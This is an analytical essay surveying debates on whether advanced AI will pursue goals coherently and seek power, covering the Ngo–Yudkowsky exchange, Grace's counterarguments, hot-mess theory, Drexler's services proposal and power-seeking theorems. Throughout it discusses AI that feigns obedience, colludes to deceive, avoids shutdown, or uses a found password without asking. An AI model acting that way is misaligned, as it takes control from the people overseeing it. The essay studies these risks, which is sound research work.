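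Ngo suggested that it could help to compare two rewards for an AI that designs tiny machines: the extra reward from starting to model humans and the extra reward from getting better at engineering. Modelling humans may bring a good deal of extra reward if a committee scores the designs, but may bring none if a physical test does. Yudkowsky objected that some abilities, like the human ability to build nuclear power plants, develop without being rewarded directly. Ngo thought that such by-products depended on how little information genes can pass on, which forces each generation to learn its goals anew. They did not pursue the point, but if Ngo is right, developers can largely infer an AI's abilities from what they reward.

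Ngo was also fairly hopeful about motives. He expected that an AI given a large amount of training data that rewards obedience would end up with a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes override that instinct, but he called it "a pretty good starting point". Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, which hardly exists. Ngo replied that human ancestors could not understand the concept of genetic fitness, so it made sense that selection had not made them care about it directly. A language model has an advantage here because its training text includes the concept of obedience. Yudkowsky also argued that strong optimisation for a target produces things that accompany the target in training. An AI rewarded for obeying could come to care about looking obedient, which Ngo recognised as a familiar worry.

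### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Ngo thought the evolution of human intelligence was a poor precedent for AI passing suddenly from shallow competence to dangerous generality. People who expect such a jump can point out that humans build spacecraft and chimpanzees don't, although the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. But Ngo thought a major change in the underlying algorithm was unlikely in so short a time, given how similar the brains are, and he wanted an explanation that didn't require one.

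His explanation was that humans have brains several times larger, a range of small adaptations that help them learn from one another, and a rich culture to learn from. On this account, chimpanzees already have a fair amount of general intelligence, but it isn't aimed at learning the skills that make humans so productive. Selection couldn't have aimed it at those skills while chimpanzees were evolving, because they had no accumulated culture to learn from. Ngo credited Paul Christiano with the broader claim that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for things like developing technology.

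Ngo added that the growth of culture is very sensitive to how faithfully people pass it on. Suppose a group invents five new techniques in each generation and hands down a fraction *r* of those it already has. Its stock settles at 5/(1 − *r*), which is 50 techniques if *r* is 0.9 and 500 if *r* is 0.99. A modest improvement in imitation therefore multiplies what the group knows by ten, with no new kind of thinking. AIs train on human culture from the start, so they have already had this gain, and he did not expect it to produce a large jump in later systems.

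Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on Ngo's notes, pointed out that other small improvements can also have outsized effects. A mind that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred gets through a hundred steps without error about 37 per cent of the time. Reducing the error rate to one step in a thousand raises that to about 90 per cent. Shulman expected effects like this in programming, engineering, management and persuasion. This counts against the view that agency will lag, because long projects are long chains of steps. An agent could gain much of its ability to complete them by becoming more accurate at each step, and every developer rewards accuracy.

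Another commenter, Beth Barnes, doubted the comparison because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. If she is right, an AI's knowledge will turn into influence more readily than a chimpanzee's social skills turn into physics. Ngo answered that Yudkowsky treats all of these tasks as fairly similar, so her distinction would not help Yudkowsky's position. That may be so, but the distinction still counts against the gap Ngo sees between understanding and power.

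Yudkowsky did not set out a rival account in the same detail. He said he had a more detailed picture of what GPT-like systems lacked, but that nobody with a correct picture would publish it, because the world would not benefit from his winning the debate that way. His caution is understandable, but it means others cannot check this part of his case. Ngo's account shows that the human precedent can be explained without a sudden change in the algorithm, though an AI could still undergo one.

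### Whether the world's messiness favours Ngo

Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had made this kind of mistake before. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued with Robin Hanson about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design, each time using the better design to make the next improvement, so that its abilities grow rapidly. Over the following decade, AI instead advanced quickly because researchers trained neural networks with far more computing power. Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writings had focused too much on one very powerful abstraction and too little on how such abstractions become messier when applied to the real world. He suspected that Yudkowsky was now relying on the abstraction of consequentialism in the same way.

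Yudkowsky objected that calling the world messy is a truism, and that it predicts nothing unless one can say how the mess will change the outcome. Ngo thought he could say how: the mess makes the high-level abstraction less applicable. Yudkowsky held that good abstractions survive some mess, and he gave a different diagnosis of his old forecast. He compared it to a company that worries about how its app will cope with a million users, then fails because it cannot hire enough programmers to build the app. The company's theory of growth was about a problem it never reached, which is a different fault from being too tidy.

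He said his arguments about self-improvement were of the same sort. They were about what happens once an AI is already far along, and he still thought they were true of that stage. He had missed a simpler way for capabilities to grow, partly because he had let Hanson's objections, and the audience's agreement with them, decide what he argued about.

Ngo thought the two diagnoses differed mainly in wording. Anyone who uses an abstraction to forecast also assumes, usually without saying so, that nothing else will break it or make it much less relevant. If that assumption is false, the forecast is wrong even though the theory behind it is sound. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state the assumption explicitly. Ngo then argued that someone told in 2008 to expect a surprising revolution in AI should have relied less on recursive self-improvement as a guide, even without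 knowing what the revolution would be. He thought the same reasoning meant that people in 2021 should be less confident in their conclusions about consequentialism.

Yudkowsky agreed that another surprise before human-level AI was quite possible, but he saw no reason to expect it in the one place where it would help. He compared that expectation to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37.

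Yudkowsky's reply shows that his failed forecast is poor evidence against his theory. The rise of neural networks did not test what a self-improving machine would do, and a system that was useful and harmless near human level would not refute his claims about superintelligence either. But whether people can rely on such a system depends on what comes first. Yudkowsky's argument needs the hidden assumption Ngo identified, that nothing else will shape events much before strongly consequentialist AI arrives. His theory of consequentialism cannot establish this, just as his theory of self-improvement could not be used to predict what would happen before an AI could improve itself.

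Ngo's claim about direction is harder to accept in the form his argument needs. Reality can differ from an abstraction without being safer. In his own example, people built capable AI without needing self-improvement first, which gave them less time. A near-human system that departs from the ideal consequentialist may be harmless, or it may be harmful in ways the ideal does not describe, for example by copying human ambition from its training text. The messiness of the real world is a reason to be less certain of Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it gives little support to Ngo's.

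Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the evidence for expected utility theory, which underlies the abstraction. The theory describes an agent that weights each possible outcome by how likely it is and how much the agent wants it. If the agent cares only about the average sum, it prefers a sure £10 to a one-in-ten chance of £50, which is worth £5 on average. Ngo said that deep theories usually lead to successful predictions that nobody had thought of, as probability theory had done, and he asked for some from this one. Yudkowsky cited the Apollo programme, and the fact that people want some things more than others and act on what they think likely. He said these were predictions even though everyone already knew the answers. He thought the many useful algorithms built on expected utility were weak evidence, since they show little about what will appear inside an advanced AI.

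Yudkowsky saw no modest alternative to theorising from known facts, since natural selection and human beings are the only two examples of general optimisation to study. He said that people who refuse to do so rely on other theories without admitting it. Ngo thought that the shortage of examples made the lack of new predictions more serious. Both positions are reasonable, but Yudkowsky's examples have a weakness here. We would see people wanting things and weighing their chances whether human-level minds were rough, distractible consequentialists, as Ngo believes, or close to the ideal. The examples therefore cannot show how far an AI near human level will fall short of that ideal.

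### Bounded tasks and open-ended training

After the debate, Ngo wrote that he expected three kinds of training to contribute to human-level AI: learning to predict text and other data, reinforcement learning on bounded tasks, and open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent over long, loosely bounded tasks in a rich environment. He assigned most of his probability of catastrophe to systems trained mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning.

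When an AI repairs a faulty program, it edits the code, a test runs, it receives its reward and the episode ends, so it gains nothing by saving anything for later. But an AI that runs a shop for a year, with the final profit as its reward, does better if it remembers its plans, keeps cash in reserve, wins over the landlord and avoids being shut down partway through. Training on such a task would reward nearly every skill in Ngo's bundle, as well as gaining and keeping power.

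Ngo thought that disaster from open-ended training was a long way off. Running a business for a year yields only one result, too slow for a method that may need many thousands of trials, and he expected rich artificial worlds to be hard to build. He also hoped that people would use AI help to judge increasingly hard bounded tasks, which would reduce the demand for open-ended training, although he conceded that this would not solve the problem of aligning an agent trained on open-ended tasks. Yudkowsky agreed that some years remained and that bounded tasks were in some sense safer, but he attributed the safety to the bounds and little or none of it to human feedback. He did not expect building the environments to be a bottleneck, since posing a problem usually takes less effort than solving it. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product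 can be extremely slow.

Researchers also use "open-ended" in another sense. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning* (2023) reports that the field has no consensus on the term, and proposes that its core is a process that keeps producing things that count as novel over an infinite horizon. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained on a vast range of simulated challenges. The agents could handle many challenges they had not seen in training. This training is open-ended in the variety of its tasks. It rewards learning new tasks quickly, which Yudkowsky would count as a step towards danger, but it need not reward plans that extend beyond a single game.

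By 2025 developers were relying heavily on reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that Ngo would have called bounded. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported in January 2025 that it had trained its reasoning model R1 by giving a language model mathematics and programming problems and rewarding answers that a fixed rule marked as correct. During training, a version that was given no worked examples went from solving about 16 to 71 per cent of problems at the first attempt on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. OpenAI's system card for Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, describes a wider mixture of tasks. Some had answers that a program could check. Others were more open-ended, and another AI model graded the results against a list of criteria.

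This partly meets the condition under which Ngo said he would have been less hopeful. It doesn't fully meet it because, as he observed in 2021, language models had learned to reason to some extent from text alone. But reinforcement learning then made them much better at reasoning, which suggests that strong reasoning and training by reward are harder to separate than they seemed with GPT-3. The rewards were still for solving a set problem, and none of these tasks resembles a year in business.

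The greater difficulty for Ngo is that developers deliberately trained models to have the persistence his imagined agent lacked. In November 2025 OpenAI announced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model it had trained to work across several context windows, the limited stretches of text that a model can process at once. When a window fills, the model condenses what matters and continues from the condensed version. OpenAI said it had watched the model work on single tasks for more than 24 hours. Companies had a commercial reason to train for persistence, because customers want agents that finish long jobs.

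Bounded and open-ended training now look like two ends of a scale. A day-long programming job that ends with a test has a clear finish, yet it rewards an agent for keeping notes, recovering from mistakes and getting round obstacles. It does not obviously reward caring about anything after the test. Ngo's case is therefore narrower than it was in 2021. He can no longer expect near-human systems to lose track of long tasks for lack of training, so his hope has to rest on their motives. Bounded rewards may teach a system to persist in tasks that others set without giving it ambitions of its own.

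Ngo did not think people could rely on that. In his later report *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, he wrote that human-level AIs will probably, by default, pursue goals that people find undesirable, and described how such goals might develop over three phases of training.

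## The view that greater intelligence need not bring single-minded pursuit of goals

Ngo thought that strong agency would arrive later than strong understanding. Other researchers doubt that machines must come to pursue goals single-mindedly, however intelligent they become. They mostly accept that a machine that maximised the wrong goal would be dangerous, but they question whether the market, training or the machine's own reasoning would produce one.

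### Ways of being goal-directed

Grace (2022) looked for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. By "superhuman" she meant somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so her doubts apply to AI near the top of the limited-capability regime as well as to AI beyond it. She pointed out that the various reasons people give to expect goal-directed AI may be reasons to expect different kinds of goal-directedness.

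The argument for catastrophe is strongest for a utility maximiser, which always takes the action that scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes, given what it believes. Such an agent has reason to want anything that gives it leverage. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project could fail for lack of energy, the two people compete for energy.

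A weaker tendency need not lead to this, because a system can bring about a result in many circumstances without seizing every opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents. Every real agent is one, since full maximisation would take more computation than any physical machine can do. They range from a thermostat to something close to a full maximiser, which upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She thinks humans are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. She places her hopes in "weak pseudo-agents", which make a result much more likely while acting less like maximisers than people do.

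Her example is a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It might tidy the house reliably, but it would not look for new ways to tidy, and it would have no reason to make itself more consistent unless a rule happened to lead it to do so. Yudkowsky's objection to the book of regulations applies here, because the number of rules becomes unmanageable once the surroundings change. The example shows that a machine can do useful work without much search, but research might still require it.

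### Pressures of unknown strength

Goal-directed systems are useful because a person can give them an objective and let them work out what to do, whereas an equally intelligent system without goals needs someone to decide what to ask it next. Defenders of the classic argument therefore reply that people will build agents whether or not intelligence requires agency. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) say in *Misalignment or misuse?* that there are strong incentives to create AI agents instead of mere tools, and that some tasks require robots that act in the physical world.

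Grace accepts the incentive but doubts that it extends to maximisation. If maximisers do great damage when their goals are slightly wrong, users who cannot state their goals exactly will suffer smaller damage long before any catastrophe, and will want systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects buyers to settle for systems that do most of what they want without intolerable side effects. These systems would probably still have more agency than is good for society, because some of the side effects fall on people other than the buyers.

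Grace described one possible future in which most customers wanted systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. Developers have since trained agents to work on a single job for a day or more, so the defenders were right about the direction of the market. But people assign these jobs, which is about as consistent with weak pseudo-agency as with an early step towards maximisation.

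Pressure might also come from inside the machine, since an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to reform them. Grace doubts that reform must lead to anything sensible. Her example is a machine that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. A trader could charge it a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. The machine would then have its apple back but be three pence poorer. Suppose it notices its inconsistency about oranges and pears and corrects it by valuing oranges no more than pears. The same three swaps would still cost it three pence. Grace guesses that useless repairs like this are rarer than useful ones, but says she does not know.

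Grace's broader complaint is that there may be real pressure towards goal-directedness, but nobody knows how strong it is or how much goal-directedness a disaster requires. She says both questions have empirical answers.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answer that existing work already addresses Grace's objections, or that a slight change to the argument removes them. Carlsmith's version would be a suitable change, since it needs only systems that plan with strategic awareness, which a pseudo-agent can do. Grace's uncertainty should also give a laboratory little reassurance, because if nobody knows where the threshold is, the laboratory can't be confident that a given system falls below it.

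### The hot mess survey

In an essay, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Humans seem to be the cleverest creatures, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. He observed that when language models misbehaved, their behaviour was muddled and depended on small details of wording or on chance. They were almost never pursuing some other clear goal. He also argued that acting only to achieve one well-defined goal is a severe constraint, which should be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

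To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities: machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both drew up a list and ranked intelligence.) Sohl-Dickstein told those ranking intelligence to ignore how effectively an entity uses its ability. He asked those ranking coherence how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals are, and how far it avoids undermining itself. He did not tell any of them his hypothesis and shuffled the lists.

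When he averaged the ranks, he found that among living creatures, among organisations and among machine-learning models, those that raters considered more intelligent tended to be those that other raters considered less coherent. He presented this in graphs and reported that the effect was larger than the standard errors, but gave no correlation coefficient in his text. Raters also thought the machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

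These rankings are impressions, and Sohl-Dickstein called the study a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. He also noted that people might mistake aims they don't understand for incoherence. A crow may be just as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand less of what it is doing. The sea anemone also does so little that it has few chances to act inconsistently. The survey is fair evidence that a small group of scientists associated intelligence with incoherence, but weak evidence about how a machine changes when its developers improve it.

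Critics had other objections to the conclusion. A reader of *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commentary on the essay, argued that people develop AI very differently from how humans and animals came into being. The survey partly answers this objection, since the trend also appeared among machine-learning models, but those were the models of early 2023. The commentary itself argues that the important question is how much a system influences its environment, however coherent it is.

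Sohl-Dickstein anticipated something like this when he suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30 per cent has an effective capability of 30. The second system is much less coherent but nearly four times as effective, so even if his theory is correct, more intelligent machines could be better at achieving their goals, including gaining power.

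Developers may also train incoherence out of their models. Sohl-Dickstein speculated that living creatures are more coherent than AI models because evolution keeps an increase in intelligence only if the creature uses it to survive and reproduce. Companies apply a similar test, since customers will not pay for ability that an agent wastes by undoing its own work. But this pressure acts mainly on performance within a task. Answering the same tax question correctly every time makes a model reliable, but it does not show whether the model's tax work and its poetry serve a common purpose. The classic argument requires a common purpose, or at least one that lasts beyond the task.

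### Many services instead of one agent

Perhaps people can obtain very advanced AI abilities without building a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that a large collection of AI services could provide them. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, because people write about all of them. But its task is only to turn one text into another, and money or a longer life would not help it translate the current sentence. Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence is limited. If the thesis is true, a superintelligence can have translating this page as its only goal. He holds that only goals of indefinite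 scope and duration make power useful in the way Bostrom described.

A goal is bounded only if it limits time and resources as well as subject matter. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a machine meant to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Grace makes the same point with a player who cares most about winning the timed game in front of her and would be foolish to spend that time raising money for better chess-playing.

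Drexler thinks that strong optimisation can help keep services within their limits. If developers penalise computing time and side effects, training will tend to remove whatever the task does not need, just as designing a car to win races leaves no room for passengers. He writes that components made this way will have no spare time to think about world domination.

This scheme would divide larger jobs among services. Some would propose designs, others would criticise or test them, and others would develop new services. AI could then speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler thought it would be hard for the critics to collude in deceiving people, because they could differ in their training, information and aims. He expected humans to keep making the strategic decisions, where the stakes are high and speed matters less.

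This answers part of the argument that research systems would be dangerous. Soares argued that on a long project, somebody has to choose each step as results come in. Under Drexler's proposal, a separate service could advise on each choice, starting afresh and finishing once it has given its advice. The protection depends on how developers score that advice. If they reward the service for the success of the whole project, it again pursues a goal that is months away, even though each of its answers takes only a minute.

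AI development since 2019 has also fit poorly with one part of the proposal. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Developers have instead built general language models that translate, write programs and make plans, so the expense of unneeded abilities has not kept developers from including them. In a later restatement of *Reframing Superintelligence* that took language models into account, Drexler still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. His distinction between bounded and open-ended tasks still holds, because a general model can do a bounded task.

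Drexler concedes much of the objection that people will want agents. He says there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services might together behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He expects people to build general agents unless somebody actively prevents it, and he considers machines that try to make as much money as possible a particularly difficult problem. His proposal is best read as showing that people can do without dangerous agents, which is useful only if they choose to.

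### Whether planning restores the incentive

Alternatively, advanced systems may be agents, but messy ones. Training may leave a system with many competing rules of thumb, each active in situations like those where it earned reward. On this account, the reward strengthened habits without becoming the system's goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this one of the two strongest objections to the claim that misaligned AI would try to take over.

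They reply that such a system would probably still be able to plan. The objection concerns how training adjusts a system over time, not how the finished system arrives at its actions. A neural network can learn to plan internally even if its training method involves no planning. Because planning solves problems more flexibly than fixed habits do, they expect any truly general AI to have learned it. Once it can plan, it should recognise that power would be useful.

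They add that a system without any planning could also seek power, because training selects useful habits and gaining control is often useful. They suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and that some might do so out of a learned habit of finding power over others rewarding. They also cite a mathematical result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, although Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* disputes what such results establish.

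The point about planning seems correct to me as far as it goes, and it refutes the idea that incoherence is enough to make an AI safe. But an agent can recognise an opportunity without taking it. Suppose a programming agent has two habits, finishing its jobs and asking before it uses a password. While planning, it works out that a password it has found would save an hour. It will use the password without asking only if the habit of finishing jobs is stronger at that moment than the habit of asking. If asking wins 999 times in 1,000 and the agent faces such a choice 10,000 times a day, it will break the rule about ten times a day. This is small, irregular power-seeking that doesn't require an overall plan.

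Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also respond to the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that extreme amounts of power generally do not promote an agent's goals better than moderate amounts, and that seizing power has downsides. They answer that disempowering humanity should be easy for a sufficiently superior AI, so the downsides should be small. By AGI they mean a system that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans, so this answer is much weaker for AI of limited capability.

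They concede that systems that are not coherent maximisers, or that have bounded goals, may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking than people sometimes assume. They list research on AI that follows habits without planning as one way to reduce the risk of takeover without making misuse easier. Such an AI would cope badly with unfamiliar problems, which would make it safer but also less useful for research.

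### Failures that look like accidents

If agency merely lags behind understanding, as Ngo thought, a laboratory should expect agency to catch up, and the worst failures may follow a long quiet period. Sohl-Dickstein instead expects people to see incoherence at every stage of development, with harms resembling industrial accidents and misinformation. A coherent system with a slightly wrong goal is more treacherous because it may cooperate until the error in its goal begins to matter.

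The two kinds of failure should look different over many runs. Suppose an agent reorganises a company's files 1,000 times and does some harm in 20 of those runs. If it is a hot mess, the 20 cases will have little in common. It might delete a folder in one and email the wrong person in another. If it is pursuing a goal of its own, the harms should have a similar result, perhaps repeatedly leaving the agent with wider access than it had before. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) have since tried to measure this kind of difference in AI models in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

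Accidents can still be terrible, and they do more harm as people entrust machines with more important work. But a laboratory could estimate how often they happen and work to reduce the rate. The record of one system would also be a rough guide to its slightly more capable successor, because added intelligence would not suddenly make a muddled assistant work single-mindedly against people.

That forecast of gradual change is mainly Sohl-Dickstein's. Grace claims only that nobody has measured the pressures towards goal-directedness, and Drexler expects some combinations of services to behave in ways their designers did not foresee. Sohl-Dickstein allows that his trend could break down at some level of intelligence, perhaps because a clever enough system would examine its own behaviour and make itself more coherent. He proposes watching whether intelligence and coherence begin to rise together.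 If they do, he says, people should worry that the more frightening kind of misalignment is coming.

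## What the theorems on coherence and power prove about limited agents

The classic argument assumes that capable machines will pursue their goals consistently and that power will serve nearly any goal they have. Mathematical theorems seem to support both assumptions. Theorems on coherence link consistent choices to the pursuit of a single measure of value, and theorems on power show that more options are useful for most goals. Few people dispute the proofs, but there is disagreement about how much they imply about real machines, since each theorem holds only for agents that meet its conditions.

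### Money pumps

Grace's machine with circular tastes in fruit could pay for a series of swaps and end up with the fruit it started with. Philosophers call such a series a money pump, and the swaps need not all have the same price. Suppose an agent would pay 3p to swap a slice of mushroom pizza for onion, 2p to swap onion for pineapple, and 1p to swap pineapple for mushroom. If it starts with mushroom, three swaps leave it with mushroom again and 6p less. If it began with £10, a trader could take it through this cycle 166 times.

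Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a similar pizza example to explain dominated strategies, which do strictly worse than some other strategy the agent could have followed. In this example, the agent could have kept its slice and its money. The loss can also be time, so the point applies to machines that never trade. For example, a programming agent that rewrites a function in one style, then another, then a third, and then goes back to the original has wasted computing time.

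How much an agent loses from circular tastes depends on how often it can repeat the cycle. Suppose the pizza agent remembers what it has given up and refuses to buy it back. It stops after two swaps, holding the pineapple slice and 5p poorer. It has still done badly by its own standards, since it prefers mushroom to pineapple, but it can't lose any more. This simple habit removes most of the loss, and so most of the pressure on the agent to make its tastes consistent.

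### What expected-utility theorems assume and conclude

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The theorem assumes that an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
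- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Circular tastes break this condition.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

The conclusion is that somebody could attach a number *u* to each outcome such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. For a lottery *L* that gives outcomes *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the average is

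*U*(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + …

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* justifies choosing this way on the simple grounds that a sensible rule should consider everything an act might bring about and give more weight to likelier results. But the theorem does not show that any particular machine meets the conditions. It also doesn't limit what the machine values, so a machine that ranks being off by noon above everything else can satisfy all four conditions.

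Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, went further and argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it makes and 0 to every other sequence. We therefore can't infer whether a machine will seek power from the fact that it maximises expected utility, unless we also know what kind of thing its utility function is about. Shah's point was that the reasons for expecting goal-directed AI have to come from somewhere other than the theorem, not that such AI was unlikely.

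One reply is that some utility functions are much more useful descriptions than others. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but adds that a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed if it is useful to model the system as maximising expected utility. The function for the twitching robot is a list of its twitches, which nobody could write down without watching the robot first. But someone who knows that a chess program is trying to win can predict that it will beat them, even if they can't predict its moves. This distinguishes the cases well, but it doesn't settle which of them a near-human system resembles.

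Grace (2021) replies differently in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, arguing that the coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they permit. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, but finds some pressure towards coherence in a system that is already at least slightly goal-directed. The twitching robot has no reason to change because it never loses anything it cares about, whereas the pizza agent loses money, which it cares about as well as toppings.

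Defenders also argue that reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards results, so an agent that goes round in circles scores badly, and one that cares about exact sequences of twitches scores nothing. This seems the best of the replies, but it makes the argument depend mainly on a claim about what developers reward rather than on the theorem. If that claim is true, trained systems will act as though they care about certain outcomes. The theorem then implies that their choices will be consistent so far as they pursue those outcomes without waste.

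### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is a stronger condition than it looks. A student might have no preference between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £100 a year for doctors would make her prefer to become a doctor. It probably wouldn't, which means her preferences are incomplete.

Gaps in preferences seem to allow a money pump too. Suppose the student holds an offer to train as a doctor with the extra £100. She swaps it for a place at a music college, since she does not prefer either. She then swaps the music place for an offer to train as a doctor without the £100, again because she has no preference between the two. She ends up £100 worse off than when she started.

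The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy, although people often cite theorems for this claim. An agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The student who follows this rule may swap medicine for music, but she then refuses the inferior medical offer. She avoids the loss without having to decide which career is better.

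Critics have answered that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow, and have asked for a realistic example of a highly capable and useful system whose preferences have gaps. They can also argue that the protective rule makes an agent behave more and more as if its preferences were complete, because each refusal restricts what it will accept later. But the restrictions depend on the order in which offers arrive, so nobody could predict the agent's choices from one utility function written in advance. People are a fair example of what the critics asked for. They do difficult work over whole careers while having gaps like the student's, so human-level ability does not require complete preferences.

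Thornley has proposed using gaps in an agent's preferences. Developers would train the agent to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, while still preferring good work to bad within any given length of time. Such an agent should not give anything up to delay its shutdown. Whether training can reliably produce one is an open question, but the coherence theorems do not rule it out.

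### The theorem about optimal policies

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and four colleagues, including Shah, tried to prove a result about power without assuming any particular goal. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, with a finite number of states. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, and each state *s* carries a reward *R*(*s*). Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor *γ* between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the highest total discounted reward.

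They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward an optimal policy collects starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front keeps the result bounded as *γ* approaches 1.

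Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the main results in a simplified form. Let *F*(*s*) be the set of futures an agent can bring about from *s*, with each future recorded as how often the agent visits each state. *F*(*s*) contains a copy of *F*(*s′*) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future in *F*(*s′*) into one in *F*(*s*). Then:

if *F*(*s*) contains a copy of *F*(*s′*), Power(*s*) ≥ₘₒₛₜ Power(*s′*).

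The symbol ≥ₘₒₛₜ means that if the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles make *s* more powerful than *s′* as the reverse. This holds for any finite set of possible reward functions and any probabilities assigned to them. A companion theorem applies the same count to actions. If two actions lead into separate regions, and one region contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal under most shuffles.

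Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single state that leads only back to itself. Because that state offers only one future, an optimal agent avoids it for most reward functions. Turner and his colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that when *γ* is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### Shutdown or the hub

A small example, invented here rather than taken from the papers, shows where the result comes from. An agent chooses between two first steps. One leads to shutdown, which is a single outcome. The other leads to a hub, from which the agent can reach any of three other outcomes. The agent cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four outcomes gets a random value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

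Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie beyond the hub, so an optimal agent goes to the hub 3/4 of the time. This holds whatever the outcomes are. If there were 99 outcomes beyond the hub instead of three, the agent would go there 99 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the agent makes mistakes. It picks its first step by tossing a coin 40 per cent of the time and chooses optimally otherwise. It takes the hub with probability

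0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65.

With 99 outcomes beyond the hub, the figure would be about 0.79. Adding more outcomes could never raise it above 0.8, because half the coin tosses send the agent to shutdown.

Limited foresight has a larger effect. An agent that cannot see past the first step does not know that the hub leads anywhere, so it chooses between two unfamiliar places and takes the hub half the time. If it notices two of the three outcomes beyond the hub, it takes the hub 2/3 of the time. The tendency to choose the hub weakens as errors increase and vanishes when foresight is short enough.

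Modest ambition does not have the same effect. Suppose the agent can see all four outcomes and picks at random among those it finds good enough. It is still equally likely to pick each outcome, so it takes the hub 3/4 of the time, just like the optimal agent. Grace's hope for systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly than maximisers therefore cannot rest on low ambition alone. Such systems would also have to overlook some of their options or care about something besides outcomes.

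### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

No real system is optimal, so Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022). A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In a simple case, the settings are the values it gives to outcomes.

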